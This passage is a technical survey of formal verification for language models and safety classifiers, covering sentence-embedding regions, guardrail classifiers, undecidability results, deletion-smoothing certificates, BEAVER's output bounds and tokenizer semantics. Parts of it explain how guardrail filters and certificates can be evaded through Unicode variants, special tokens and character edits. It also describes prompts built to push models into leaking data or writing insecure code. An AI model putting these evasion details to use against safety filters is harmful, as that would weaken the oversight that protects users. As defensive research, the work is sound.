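Someone also has to decide which substitutions belong on the list. Casadio and colleagues cite an example from Jia and colleagues in which replacing "good" with "best" changes whether one sentence follows from another. In that case, a proof that the network's answer stays the same would certify an error. Most of the networks in these studies have around 100,000 parameters. Researchers usually include interval bounds in the training objective, because the bounds on an ordinarily trained network would be too loose.

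Some regions allow for changes in length. Welbl and colleagues (2020) used interval bounds to verify that a small attention model does not become more confident, no matter which words are deleted. Other certificates work directly on edits to the token sequence, without a region of vectors.

### One vector for a whole sentence

Casadio and colleagues avoid the fixed number of rows in another way, by using Sentence-BERT or a similar model to turn the whole sentence into one vector, as in the safeNLP benchmark. Sentences with a misspelling, a missing word or completely different phrasing therefore all give vectors in the same space. The verifier examines only the small classifier, with about 10,000 parameters, that takes this vector as input.

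They also use that benchmark's two datasets. One has 6,800 questions related to "Are you a robot?". About half are real requests for disclosure or ambiguous questions, and Casadio and colleagues count the ambiguous ones as requests, to be safe. The other has 2,917 medical and non-medical queries. Their program ANTONIO builds boxes around variants of a sentence, including typing errors such as "Are you a robt?", changes to words such as "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?", and rephrasings by language models. Before drawing a box, it rotates the space to line up the axes with the directions in which the vectors vary most.

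The rotation matters because a box with sides parallel to the axes fits diagonal data badly. If the vectors lie near the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the box has an area of 4 and is mostly empty. A box fitted after a 45-degree rotation is long and thin. The convex hull is the tightest convex shape around the points, but the time to compute it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For ten points in 30 dimensions, that is about 10¹⁵ steps.

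Casadio and colleagues use two measures. Verifiability is the percentage of regions for which the verifier proves that the classifier gives the right answer. Generalisability is the percentage of new variants whose vectors fall inside the regions. When the regions are balls, improving one measure worsens the other. A made-up example in two dimensions shows why. The original sentence is at (0, 0), and the classifier is right exactly when the second coordinate is below 0.5. The listed variants are at (1, 0.1) and (3, 0.2), and two new variants are at (2, 0.1) and (2, −0.1).

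| Region | Proof succeeds | New variants covered |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball, radius 0.4 | yes | 0 of 2 |
| ℓ∞ ball, radius 3 | no | 2 of 2 |
| Box around the listed variants | yes | 1 of 2 |

The small ball can be verified but contains no other sentence. The large ball contains all the sentences but extends far across the boundary in a direction in which they don't vary. The box is long only in directions in which the variants differ. In experiments, Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built from variants were more verifiable and more generalisable than balls. By comparing volumes, they attribute the improvement partly to better size and partly to better shape.

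Casadio and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on the worst points they could find inside the boxes were generally easier to verify than classifiers trained on the worst points inside balls, or on data with the extra variants added. The gain was largest with the most sophisticated variants, which came from Polyjuice, a language model trained to rewrite sentences, and generalisability did not fall. So the regions can help to train a better classifier even if no deployed system relies on the proofs.

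Generalisability depends on how the test variants are generated. If the same program produces both the sentences that define a box and the ones that test it, high coverage shows only that the box suits that program's output. People who want to know whether they are talking to a machine may phrase the question in ways the program never produces. Casadio and colleagues call the measure a heuristic for this reason, and note that a classifier could be verified on every region even if those regions contained no unseen sentences.

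A region can also include sentences that it should exclude, which Casadio and colleagues call an embedding error. They asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. The new sentence's vector may still lie in the box around the original. One remedy is to shrink the box until it excludes every known sentence of the other class, but this also excludes some correct sentences, and unlisted sentences of the other class can remain inside.

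As with safeNLP, the guarantee about text covers only the listed variants. Extending it to all sentences with one typing error, for example, would require proving that Sentence-BERT maps each of them into a verified box. If there are few enough, one can check this by running them all through Sentence-BERT.

### Guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier is a model that reads messages to or from a chatbot and blocks harmful ones. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, May 2026) places the region even later in the computation, at the last hidden state, which is the single vector that the classifier computes from the entire text just before its final score. The classifier then takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. It blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

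For a box, the lowest score can be calculated without a search. The sigmoid always increases, so the score is lowest where the weighted sum is smallest, which is at the lower end of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper end of each coordinate with a negative one. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1, and the first coordinate runs from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 3, the smallest sum is 2·1 − 3 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, this score is too low and the proof fails. If the second coordinate ran only from 0 to 1, the smallest sum would be 1 and the lowest score 0.73, so every vector in the box would provably count as harmful.

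Kezins and colleagues trained three such classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built boxes from 10,000 toxic exchanges. They tried one large box and several smaller ones around clusters. Every configuration failed for every model, so none of the three has a deterministic guarantee.

The failures occurred partly because some of the toxic exchanges used to build the boxes already scored far below the threshold, as low as 0.003 for the Llama classifier, whose threshold is 0.80. The single large box contains all 10,000 vectors, so it was bound to fail, and running the classifier on the exchanges was enough to show this. The failures are real, but in this case the verifier added little to ordinary testing.

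The boxes' coverage of new toxic text also varied by model. In a separate test, a single box built from 9,900 toxic exchanges contained 83 of 100 others for GPT-2 but only 23 for Llama. Yet the Llama classifier was the most accurate of the three on the test set, at 98.5%, so a classifier evidently can perform well even when harmful texts do not lie close together.

The only positive results are probabilistic. Kezins and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors and calculated how much of that mixture lies above the threshold.

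| Classifier | Standard threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

They set the lower threshold so that the classifier caught all 100 toxic exchanges in the test set. For Llama, this was the same as the standard threshold. At the lower threshold, BERT also blocked 59 of the 100 harmless exchanges, compared with 6 at the standard threshold.

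These percentages apply to vectors drawn from the fitted distribution, not to prompts. A harmful prompt may produce a vector in a part of the space where the distribution has almost no weight. There is no guarantee for kinds of harm that were missing from the 10,000 exchanges, such as help with weapons or self-harm. Kezins and colleagues also cannot turn a low-scoring vector back into a prompt, so a failed proof does not give developers a new example to fix. The percentages also don't measure the risk from an attacker, who keeps changing prompts until one gets through rather than drawing them at random.

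## Proofs about token sequences and output distributions

A region of vectors is easy for a verifier to calculate with, but almost no point in it corresponds to a text. Other methods prove facts about the token sequences a model might read or write. Each of these sequences decodes to a text, but the number of sequences the methods must handle grows exponentially with length.

### Does a transformer accept anything at all?

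Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects token sequences accepts any sequence at all. Many verification problems have this form. For example, to prove that a transformer accepts a key only when a value follows it, one shows that it accepts no sequence in which a key has no value after it.

They prove that the question is undecidable for a class of transformers common in theoretical work, so no program can answer it correctly for every member of the class. These transformers use hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the best-matching positions. Their position embeddings contain the position i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i.

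The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The player has a finite set of tile types, with rules for which types may stand side by side and which may stand one above the other. The task is to fill a triangle of any size, with given types for the first and last tile:

```
t0
t1 t2
t3 t4 t5
t6 t7 t8 t9
```

No program can decide whether such a puzzle has a solution, because the rules can force each row to describe a computer's memory one step after the memory described in the row above. A solution then exists only if the computer's program eventually stops.

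Sälzer and colleagues build a transformer that reads the tiles as one sequence, t0, t1, t2 and so on, and accepts exactly the correct solutions. Its first two layers compute each tile's row and column from the position embedding. In the third layer, one attention head attends to the next tile and another attends to the tile below. For t4, these are t5 and t7. The tile below a tile in row i is i + 1 positions later, counting rows from 0, so a head can find it from the row number. A fourth layer collects any violations. A program that could decide whether such a transformer accepts any input could also decide whether the puzzle has a solution, which no program can do in general.

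The result rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and automatic for the whole class. It does not rule out incomplete verifiers such as those based on bound propagation, and the question becomes decidable under some restrictions:

| Restriction | Does the transformer accept anything? |
|---|---|
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length | Undecidable |
| At most n tokens | Decidable, NP-complete in n |
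| Fixed number of bits, periodic position embeddings | Decidable in nondeterministic exponential time |
| Fixed number of bits, any position embeddings | Decidable, at least as hard as any problem in nondeterministic exponential time |

With a fixed number of bits and periodic positional encodings, the transformer can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Any very long accepted sequence therefore contains a stretch that one can remove without changing the result. If the transformer accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most exponential length, so a search can stop at that length.

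Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the question remains undecidable with softmax attention. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, cite a theorem from *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) that it does, even with two layers.

Verification at fixed precision can also be harder than the table suggests. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers whose attention picks a single position and can be limited to earlier or later positions. They describe a program, convertible to such a transformer, that accepts only sequences that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, so the shortest accepted sequence contains 16 numbers. A cleverer construction gives small transformers whose shortest accepted sequence has a length doubly exponential in the transformer's size. Under standard assumptions,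 deciding whether such a transformer accepts any sequence, or whether two of them are equivalent, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. This doesn't contradict the table, because attention in the models of Sälzer and colleagues always covers every position and averages over ties.

### Prompts of bounded length

Real models have a maximum input length, so for them the question is decidable in principle. Feng and Stiller analyze how hard it is to determine whether any prompt of up to L tokens makes a model leak a secret. If the model picks each token deterministically, running it on a leaking prompt is enough to confirm the leak. Proving that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete, so unless NP = co-NP, some true claims of this kind have no short proof that a program can check quickly.

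Sampling makes the problem harder. The claim becomes that every prompt leaks with probability at most, say, 0.5, and checking this for even one prompt can require counting exponentially many random outcomes. As with the sum over encodings, the difficulty comes from choices that affect later computation. If the only randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities, a program can read the leak probability from the table.

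Some restricted models are easy to verify. Bollig calls the search for architectures with decidable properties a crucial research area. Feng and Stiller give an example with one attention head over the whole input. The head computes a weighted average A/B, where A and B are sums with one term per token. To check whether A/B can exceed 1.5, one can check whether A − 1.5B can exceed 0. Because A − 1.5B is also a sum with one term per token, a program can find its largest value without trying every sequence.

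The method also works if a finite automaton describes the allowed prompts, because the program then looks for the path with the largest total. The method could therefore take as input the automata for canonical sequences or for all encodings of a set of texts. Earlier layers may mix neighbouring tokens, but the running time is exponential in the number of tokens they mix. With a vocabulary of 256,000, even pairs of tokens give 6.5 × 10¹⁰ cases. Two layers of attention over the whole input make the problem co-NP-complete again, even if each layer has only one head.

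Feng and Stiller also measured how often random testing misses leaks. They planted secrets in models and ran all 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt leaked the secret. A tester who tried 256 of the prompts at random would find no leak in 41% of these combinations on average. In one of 48 combinations, the verdict for the whole set of prompts depended on whether the computer ran the prompts one at a time or in batches, so a complete check also has to specify how the model is run.

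### Certificates against edits

Randomised deletion gives guarantees for much larger models by changing the classifier. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method for sequences in general, and *CERT-ED* (2024) applied it to text. The new, "smoothed" classifier works as follows:

1. Delete each token of the input independently with probability p.
2. Run the original classifier on what remains.
3. Repeat many times and return the most frequent label.

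For example, with p = 0.5, the sequence (ab, b) becomes (ab, b), (ab), (b) or the empty sequence, each with probability 0.25. If the original classifier labels the first three "safe", "safe" has a score of 0.75.

The guarantee covers every sequence within r edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Apply the same random deletions to the original and the edited sequence. With probability at least pʳ, this removes every token in which they differ, and the classifier then sees the same input in both cases. The score of a label can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ. With two labels and a score of μ for the winner, the label cannot change as long as

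μ − (1 − pʳ) > 0.5.

| Deletion rate p | Tokens left of 200, on average | Radius if μ = 0.8 | Radius if μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 35 | 59 |

These radii follow from the inequality, and the scores are only examples. In practice, a higher deletion rate also lowers the score, because the classifier receives less of the text. *CERT-ED* fine-tunes the classifier on texts with deleted tokens to counter this drop.

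A fixed deletion rate works poorly for some input lengths. At p = 0.9, a five-token sentence loses all its tokens 59% of the time. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore lets the rate depend on the input, for instance on its length. An insertion can then change the rate for every other token, so the simple argument above no longer applies. *AdaptDel* proves bounds that allow for different rates before and after the edit.

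These certificates cover edits that change the number of tokens, which a ball around an embedding does not. They also require no access to the network's internals, so a larger network only makes each run slower. But a 200-token text has 2²⁰⁰ possible deletions, so a program has to estimate μ from a sample and use a lower confidence bound. The certificate can then be wrong with a small probability that the user chooses. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one.

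### Token edits and character edits

*CERT-ED* deletes tokens, so its radius counts token edits, but people edit characters when they misspell words or try to evade a filter. In the three-token example, changing "ab" to "bb" is one character edit but two token edits, a replacement and an insertion, because the single token ab becomes b, b.

For this tokenizer, one character edit requires at most two token edits. Inserting or deleting a character requires at most one, and a replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion. A radius of five token edits therefore covers any two character edits. For other tokenizers there may be no useful maximum. With Nidhögg's list of six rules, adding one "b" to the front of a text can change all its tokens. The number of token edits then grows with the length of the text, so no fixed token radius covers one character edit for texts of every length.

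A single token edit can also amount to many character edits, as when an unrelated word replaces the token "telecommunications". A token certificate therefore covers some large changes to a text but may miss a small one.

Deleting characters before tokenization avoids the conversion. The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, which now includes the tokenizer, so it gives a radius in character edits without a formal definition of τ. However, the classifier has to work on text with most of its characters missing, which the tokenizer will usually break into short, unfamiliar pieces.

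### Searching the outputs for one prompt

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, fix the prompt and build a tree of possible responses that contains only the most likely next tokens at each step. They stop adding tokens when their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, or when there are k of them, and combine all the others into a single "rest" state. A model checker, a program that verifies systems with finitely many states, then computes, for instance, the probability that the text becomes biased within the next L tokens. The result is exact for the reduced tree, but the tree doesn't include what happens after the "rest" state.

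*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) uses this kind of search to bound the probability P that the full model's response to a prompt passes a checker. The user supplies the prompt and the checker, which is a deterministic program that passes or fails each complete response.

It stores the responses it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a node is the product of the next-token probabilities on the path to it. The ends of the branches form the frontier, which has three parts: responses that passed, responses that failed, and unresolved sequences. The bounds are

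lower bound = total probability of the responses that passed,
upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses that failed.

The gap between them is the total probability of the unresolved sequences. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved sequence. If it is a complete response, the checker passes or fails it. Otherwise, BEAVER runs the network once and adds a branch for every possible next token. It stops when no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε.

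For example, suppose the model is the made-up one from the discussion of string probabilities, which writes at most two tokens. The checker fails any text that contains "bb", and ε is 0.08.

| Step | Sequence | Probability | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | expand | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | ab | 0.50 | expand | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | a | 0.30 | expand | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | ab, stop | 0.25 | "ab" passes | 0.25 | 1 |
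| 5 | a, stop | 0.12 | "a" passes | 0.37 | 1 |
| 6 | stop | 0.10 | empty text passes | 0.47 | 1 |
| 7 | b | 0.10 | expand | 0.47 | 1 |
| 8 | ab, b | 0.10 | "abb" fails | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 9 | ab, ab | 0.10 | "abab" passes | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 10 | a, a | 0.09 | "aa" passes | 0.66 | 0.90 |

In step 2, BEAVER runs the network on the sequence ab. The next-token probabilities are 0.1 for a, 0.2 for b, 0.2 for ab and 0.5 for stopping. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives the probabilities of the four new unresolved sequences, which are 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.25. The bounds don't change, because no response has been checked yet. After ten steps and four runs of the network, P must lie between 0.66 and 0.90, and its true value is 0.88.

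The bounds are valid after every step, so a user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of expansion reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the network. A sequence is never more probable than its own beginning, so any method has to expand every unfinished sequence with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. Fewer than 1/ε sequences of any given length have a probability above ε, so responses of up to 32 tokens with ε = 0.001 need fewer than 32,000 runs.

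A checker can sometimes decide whether a response passes before the response ends. In Wadhwa and colleagues' example, a model answers with shell commands, and any response that contains "rm" or "chmod" fails. BEAVER needs eight runs and gets bounds of 0.58 and 0.91 when it checks only complete responses. If it also checks unfinished ones, it needs five runs and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

### Results on five models

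Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Responses were checked for email addresses from a leaked collection, insecure C or C++ code, and toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, each with a system prompt that pushes the model to misbehave. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the response fails the check more than 10% of the time, safe if it proves the opposite, and undecided otherwise.

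| Model | Email addresses: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

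Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity. For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues also computed bounds from randomly sampled responses by adding up the probabilities of the distinct responses. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the network runs. Sampling has to generate a full response each time, and repeated responses don't improve the bounds. On email addresses, the two methods gave almost the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs.

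Proving a prompt safe is often harder than proving it risky. BEAVER must find passing responses with a total probability of at least 90% to prove a prompt safe, but failing responses that total more than 10% are enough to prove it risky. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below ε, so BEAVER may leave a prompt undecided even if the model nearly always refuses.

Longer responses make this worse, because the probability spreads over more sequences. These tests limited responses to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. At each expansion, BEAVER dropped the least likely tokens to save memory, but it kept their probability in the upper bound, so the bounds stayed valid.

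### What BEAVER's bounds cover

Each bound covers one tokenized prompt, so BEAVER runs the tokenizer once on the input and needs no general definition of τ. The bound does not carry over to any other prompt, even the same request with one more space. To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set for each task. For each model, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the email set are risky. This statistical claim applies to a set they built and does not identify which prompts outside the sample are risky.

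The bounds also assume that the program samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They do not cover the many applications that lower the temperature to favour likely tokens. A response that reaches the length limit counts as complete, so the bounds exclude harmful text that would have come later.

In the formal definition, the checker reads a sequence of tokens. The three checkers in the experiments match patterns in text or classify text, so the program has to decode each response first. BEAVER treats different encodings of a text as separate responses and adds up their probabilities, so in the example both the token ab and the sequence a, b count towards "ab". Its upper bound therefore includes non-canonical outputs, which a safety claim about the original model requires.

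The toxicity checker's result still depends on how the response is split into tokens. The checker fails a response if any prefix scores as toxic, but BEAVER tests only the prefixes that end at a token boundary. Suppose the classifier scored "hell" as toxic but not "hello". The response "hello" would then pass as one token but fail as "hell" and "o", although the user sees the same text. Testing the prefix after every character would avoid this problem.

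Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning, then computed bounds for the answer that follows it. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security checker, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped just before the insecure line.

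### Automata extracted from transformers

BEAVER explores the responses to one prompt. If an automaton could replace the model, one could apply automata algorithms to all inputs at once. Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to build such an automaton from a transformer with a single attention layer.

They first rewrite attention as a recurrent neural network, which reads one token at a time and updates a fixed number of values. For a given query, the network only has to store the total weight and the weighted average so far. Suppose two tokens have weight 1 each and the values 2 and 4. After the first token, the total is 1 and the average is 2. After the second, the total is 2 and the average is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, which is the correct attention result. The published construction divides by the total once more at the end, which would give 1.5. This looks like a slip, and the equivalence holds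 without that division. The network also needs the last token's query from the start, so a machine that reads from left to right would have to keep a separate pair of values for each possible last token.

The second step approximates the recurrent network by a weighted automaton, a finite automaton whose transitions carry numbers. The automaton multiplies the numbers along each path and adds the results. To find one, Agarwal and colleagues build a table with a row for every beginning p and a column for every ending s, and enter the network's output on the combined sequence ps. By a classical theorem, a weighted automaton with d states can exactly compute a function if the full, infinite table has rank d. For instance, if the output halves with every token, each row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1 and one state is enough.

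A finite weighted automaton can generally only approximate attention. For example, a single head can compute the share of a's in a sequence. For the beginning "a" followed by i copies of "b" and the ending of j copies of "b", the table entry is 1/(i + j + 1). These entries form the Hilbert matrix, which has infinite rank, so no finite weighted automaton computes this share exactly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore limit the table to sequences of at most θ tokens, but it still has a row for every such sequence. With θ = 2, that is 13 rows for the three-token vocabulary and about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ for a vocabulary of 256,000.

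They also give a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as some weighted automaton. The test needs only samples, so it could apply to a model whose weights are secret. But if it allows the two distributions to differ by a total of 0.01 over all sequences, the probability of a particular kind of output can differ by up to 0.005. Even if the automaton never produces harmful text, the model could therefore produce it once in 200 responses.

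### Programs that behave like transformers

One can also start from a small program whose meaning is exact. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, verify programs in C-RASP, a language that can count how often a condition has held so far. Theoretical and experimental work suggests that C-RASP describes the tasks that transformers can learn from short examples and carry over to longer inputs. The following program recognises correctly nested brackets:

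```
L := #"["
R := #"]"
V := L < R
D := (#V = 0) and (L = R)
```

L and R count the opening and closing brackets up to the current position. V is true wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The program accepts if V is never true and the two counts are equal at the end.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control systems, and give the result to the model checker Kind2, which can prove that two programs accept the same strings, that one accepts only strings the other accepts, or that a program accepts nothing. Unlike a VNN-LIB query, these proofs cover strings of every length. The general problem is undecidable, so Kind2 cannot give an answer in every case.

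The method can also search for programs. A random search proposes a candidate, Kind2 compares it with a given program, and any counterexample becomes a new test for the next candidate. With a limit of 300 seconds, the search found a verified equivalent program for 15 of 18 benchmark languages. The benchmarks include nested brackets, strings with more a's than b's, and strings of a's followed by b's. None of the programs came from a trained transformer, so the proofs don't apply to any existing model.

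The alphabets are also very small, and a change of alphabet can break a program. The string "][" is not correctly nested, and the program above rejects it because V is true after the first character. But if a tokenizer makes "][" a single token, and the program adds one to both counts when it reads that token, V is never true and the program accepts the string. Someone would have to rewrite the rules for each vocabulary's tokens and prove that the new program is equivalent to the old one on text.

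### Solver-checked circuits

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, starts from trained networks but verifies only a circuit, a small set of connections that performs one task. One task is to choose the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one. Somani states four properties of a circuit:

- it makes the same choice as a simple reference program on every input in a fixed set
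- irrelevant changes to the input do not affect the choice
- removing any one of its connections changes the choice for at least one input
- small changes to the last internal vector do not affect the choice

The small model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. All four properties hold for its quotation and bracket circuits, on 128 inputs per task. With so few inputs, one can check the first property by running the circuit on each input. A solver is more useful for the last property, which covers infinitely many vectors.

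To make the proofs work at the size of GPT-2 small, Somani had to replace softmax and the activation function with piecewise linear functions, remove all 25 normalisation steps, and replace the relevant attention heads with short programs that select positions by fixed rules. The resulting quotation circuit has three connections. A solver verified all four properties on 1,280 fixed prompts in 67 seconds. On a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that chose correctly on every prompt needed all 144 attention heads.

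Somani states that the verified model is the rebuilt one, not the original. In the small model, training after such a replacement sometimes taught the network to bypass the new program. In the larger model, Somani therefore froze all other parameters during the final training so that no new bypass could form.

The properties compare the scores of only two tokens, a single and a double quotation mark, so they do not show that the model would output either one. GPT-2's vocabulary also contains tokens that combine other punctuation with a quotation mark, such as a full stop followed by a double quotation mark. A model that outputs this token also closes the quotation, but the theorem doesn't account for it.

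### The alphabet in these proofs

Most of these methods take the token alphabet as given. Feng and Stiller fix a finite token vocabulary, Gross and colleagues define a string as a sequence of tokens, and Agarwal and colleagues use the model's vocabulary as their alphabet. This makes little difference to the undecidability results, which concern finite alphabets in general. But a positive result for "every sequence in D" becomes a guarantee about a set of texts only if someone proves that D contains the encoding of every text in the set. For BPE merges, the automata described earlier can supply such a D. The verifier must then accept an automaton as input, and among the methods here, only the algorithm for a single attention head over the whole input does so directly.

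## What a semantics must specify for a guarantee about text

A guarantee about text has the form "for every string s in S, Q(f(E(τ(s)))) holds". If part of this formula has no definition, or has one that doesn't match the running system, a correct proof can produce a false certificate, which is a guarantee that fails for texts people type. Seven things need a definition.

### Seven definitions and their false certificates

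The definition of the text domain S must specify whether strings consist of bytes or characters, and which normal form they are in. Suppose someone proves that a filter flags every message containing "café", with é written as one code point. If the tokenizer does not normalise, a message with é written as "e" plus a combining accent has different tokens. The proof doesn't cover that message, and the filter may let it through.

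The encoder τ must include every stage from special tokens to the chat template, in a fixed version. Zhang and Cao register each tokenizer version under a hash of its contents and store its special-token rules, normalisation settings, splitting rules, vocabulary and merge list. But a hash can cover too few files. For one Qwen model, seven special tokens appear only in a separate configuration file. According to Zhang and Cao's release notes, the Python version of their software gives each of these tokens a single ID, while the Rust version reads only the main tokenizer file and encodes the same characters as ordinary text. A proof based on the main file that users cannot type these control tokens would therefore hold for the Rust version but not for the Python version.

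Even the merge stage alone is easy to define wrongly. Berglund and van der Merwe's original condition for a proper rule list, given earlier, is too weak to make the SentencePiece and Hugging Face definitions agree. Nidhögg gives a counterexample with the rules a+a, a+b, a+ab, aab+aa and aa+b, ranked from highest to lowest. On "aabaab", both definitions first reach aa, b, aa, b. SentencePiece then applies aa+b once, which makes the higher-ranked rule aab+aa applicable, and ends with aabaa, b. The Hugging Face definition applies aa+b twice in a row and ends with aab, aab. The list still counts as proper because a+ab, which ranks above aab+aa, also produces aab. The revised paper adds the condition that no lower-ranked rule may produce a token that a higher-ranked rule joins, which makes the two definitions agree. Nidhögg's tests also confirm that Hugging Face's current library follows the SentencePiece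 definition, which it matched on all 124,160 inputs with lists that break this condition.

The semantics must also specify whether the decoder κ drops special tokens. Zhang and Cao's decoder drops them by default, while Hugging Face's keeps them. A proof that the output never contains "ab" can be wrong if it assumes that special tokens stay in the text but the user's program drops them, as with the dropped byte FF earlier.

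The semantics must also define which token sequences the model can receive. Suppose the tokens a, b and ab again have the embeddings −2, 1 and 2, and a small classifier returns the average of |x| over the tokens of a text. The canonical encoding of "ab" scores 2, so the guarantee that "ab" scores at least 1.8 holds if the model receives only canonical encodings. It can fail if the program feeds the model's earlier output back as token IDs, because "ab" can then arrive as a, b, which scores (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

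Sequences of different lengths must also become tensors of a fixed shape, usually by padding. Suppose the program pads the single token ab to length two with the embedding 0. A classifier that ignores the padding returns 2, and one that includes it returns (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The claim that "ab" never scores above 1.2 could then be proved for the second classifier but would be false for the first. *TorchLean* notes that a certificate for the wrong padding or attention mask "is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation". The TorchLean framework includes the mask in the definition of attention. It also includes the shape in a tensor's type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible shapes.

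The perturbation set must consist of strings. Suppose "ab" is encoded as one token and the only other tokens are "a" and "b". A tool that replaces one token with any other covers the texts "a" and "b", but it never checks "aa" and "bb", which result from replacing one letter. Converting between token edits and character edits is difficult in general. Nidhögg proves that, for a given rule list, it can be decided in polynomial time whether there is a limit on how many tokens one character edit can change. For some lists of m rules, this limit is about m²/10, even when the rules are in the right order.

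Finally, a claim about generated text needs a definition of the output distribution, including the sum over encodings, the sampling temperature and the length limit. The claim also assumes that the network gives the same probabilities every time. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts through Llama 3.1 8B alone and in batches, using the default mode of the serving program vLLM. Only 177 of 296 pairs of outputs were identical to the last bit. A narrow bound computed from one run may therefore fail in another.

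Vosti is a serving program with a machine-checked proof that, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and sampler state always give identical scores. The core engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof, and the proof relies on assumptions about the compiler and the graphics processor. Its specification defines the prompt as a sequence of tokens rather than text. Qin and colleagues point out that determinism does not guarantee correctness, since an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism.

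### One guarantee, from text to queries

An example is the claim that the classifier's score stays at or above 0.8 when someone replaces at most one character of "ab" with another letter from {a, b}. The definition of the perturbation set gives three strings, and the definition of τ gives their tokens.

| String | Change | Tokens | IDs | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | none | ab | 2 | 1 | 2 |
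| aa | second letter | a, a | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| bb | first letter | b, b | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

A VNN-LIB query has a fixed input shape, so the claim becomes two queries, one for length one, which allows only the ID sequence (2), and one for length two, which allows (0, 0) or (1, 1). Each query tests whether an allowed input scores below 0.8. None of the three allowed inputs does, so the claim holds. The claim is about text because the table contains every string in the perturbation set with its encoding.

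Whether the proof succeeds depends on how the query describes the two sequences of length two. A box around their embeddings runs from −2 to 1 at both positions and includes the point (0, 0), where the score is 0, so the proof would fail. Allowing a or b at each position independently is more precise, but it adds two sequences. The sequence a, b is a non-canonical encoding of "ab", and the sequence b, a takes two replacements to reach. Both score 1.5, so the proof still succeeds. However, a proof that the score is always a whole number would fail, even though all three strings have whole-number scores.

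### The general method and its growth

For longer texts, a finite automaton can describe the perturbation set. Each state records how many characters the automaton has read and how many of them differ from the original. For "ab" with one replacement, five states are enough. Composing this automaton with the tokenizer's transducer gives an automaton for the token sequences. A program then groups these sequences by length and passes each group to a verifier.

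The table shows how the set grows for a 100-character text if each character can become any of the other 94 printable ASCII characters.

| Replacements allowed | Strings | States in the edit automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,401 | 201 |
| up to 2 | 43.7 million | 300 |
| up to 3 | 134 billion | 398 |

Checking every string at 100 runs of the network per second would take about a minute and a half for one replacement, five days for two and more than forty years for three. The automaton barely grows as the number of replacements increases. For three replacements, combining the edit automaton with Cognetta and Okazaki's 6,400-state automaton for a vocabulary of 32,000 gives at most 2.5 million pairs of states. There are at most 100 groups, because each token contains at least one character.

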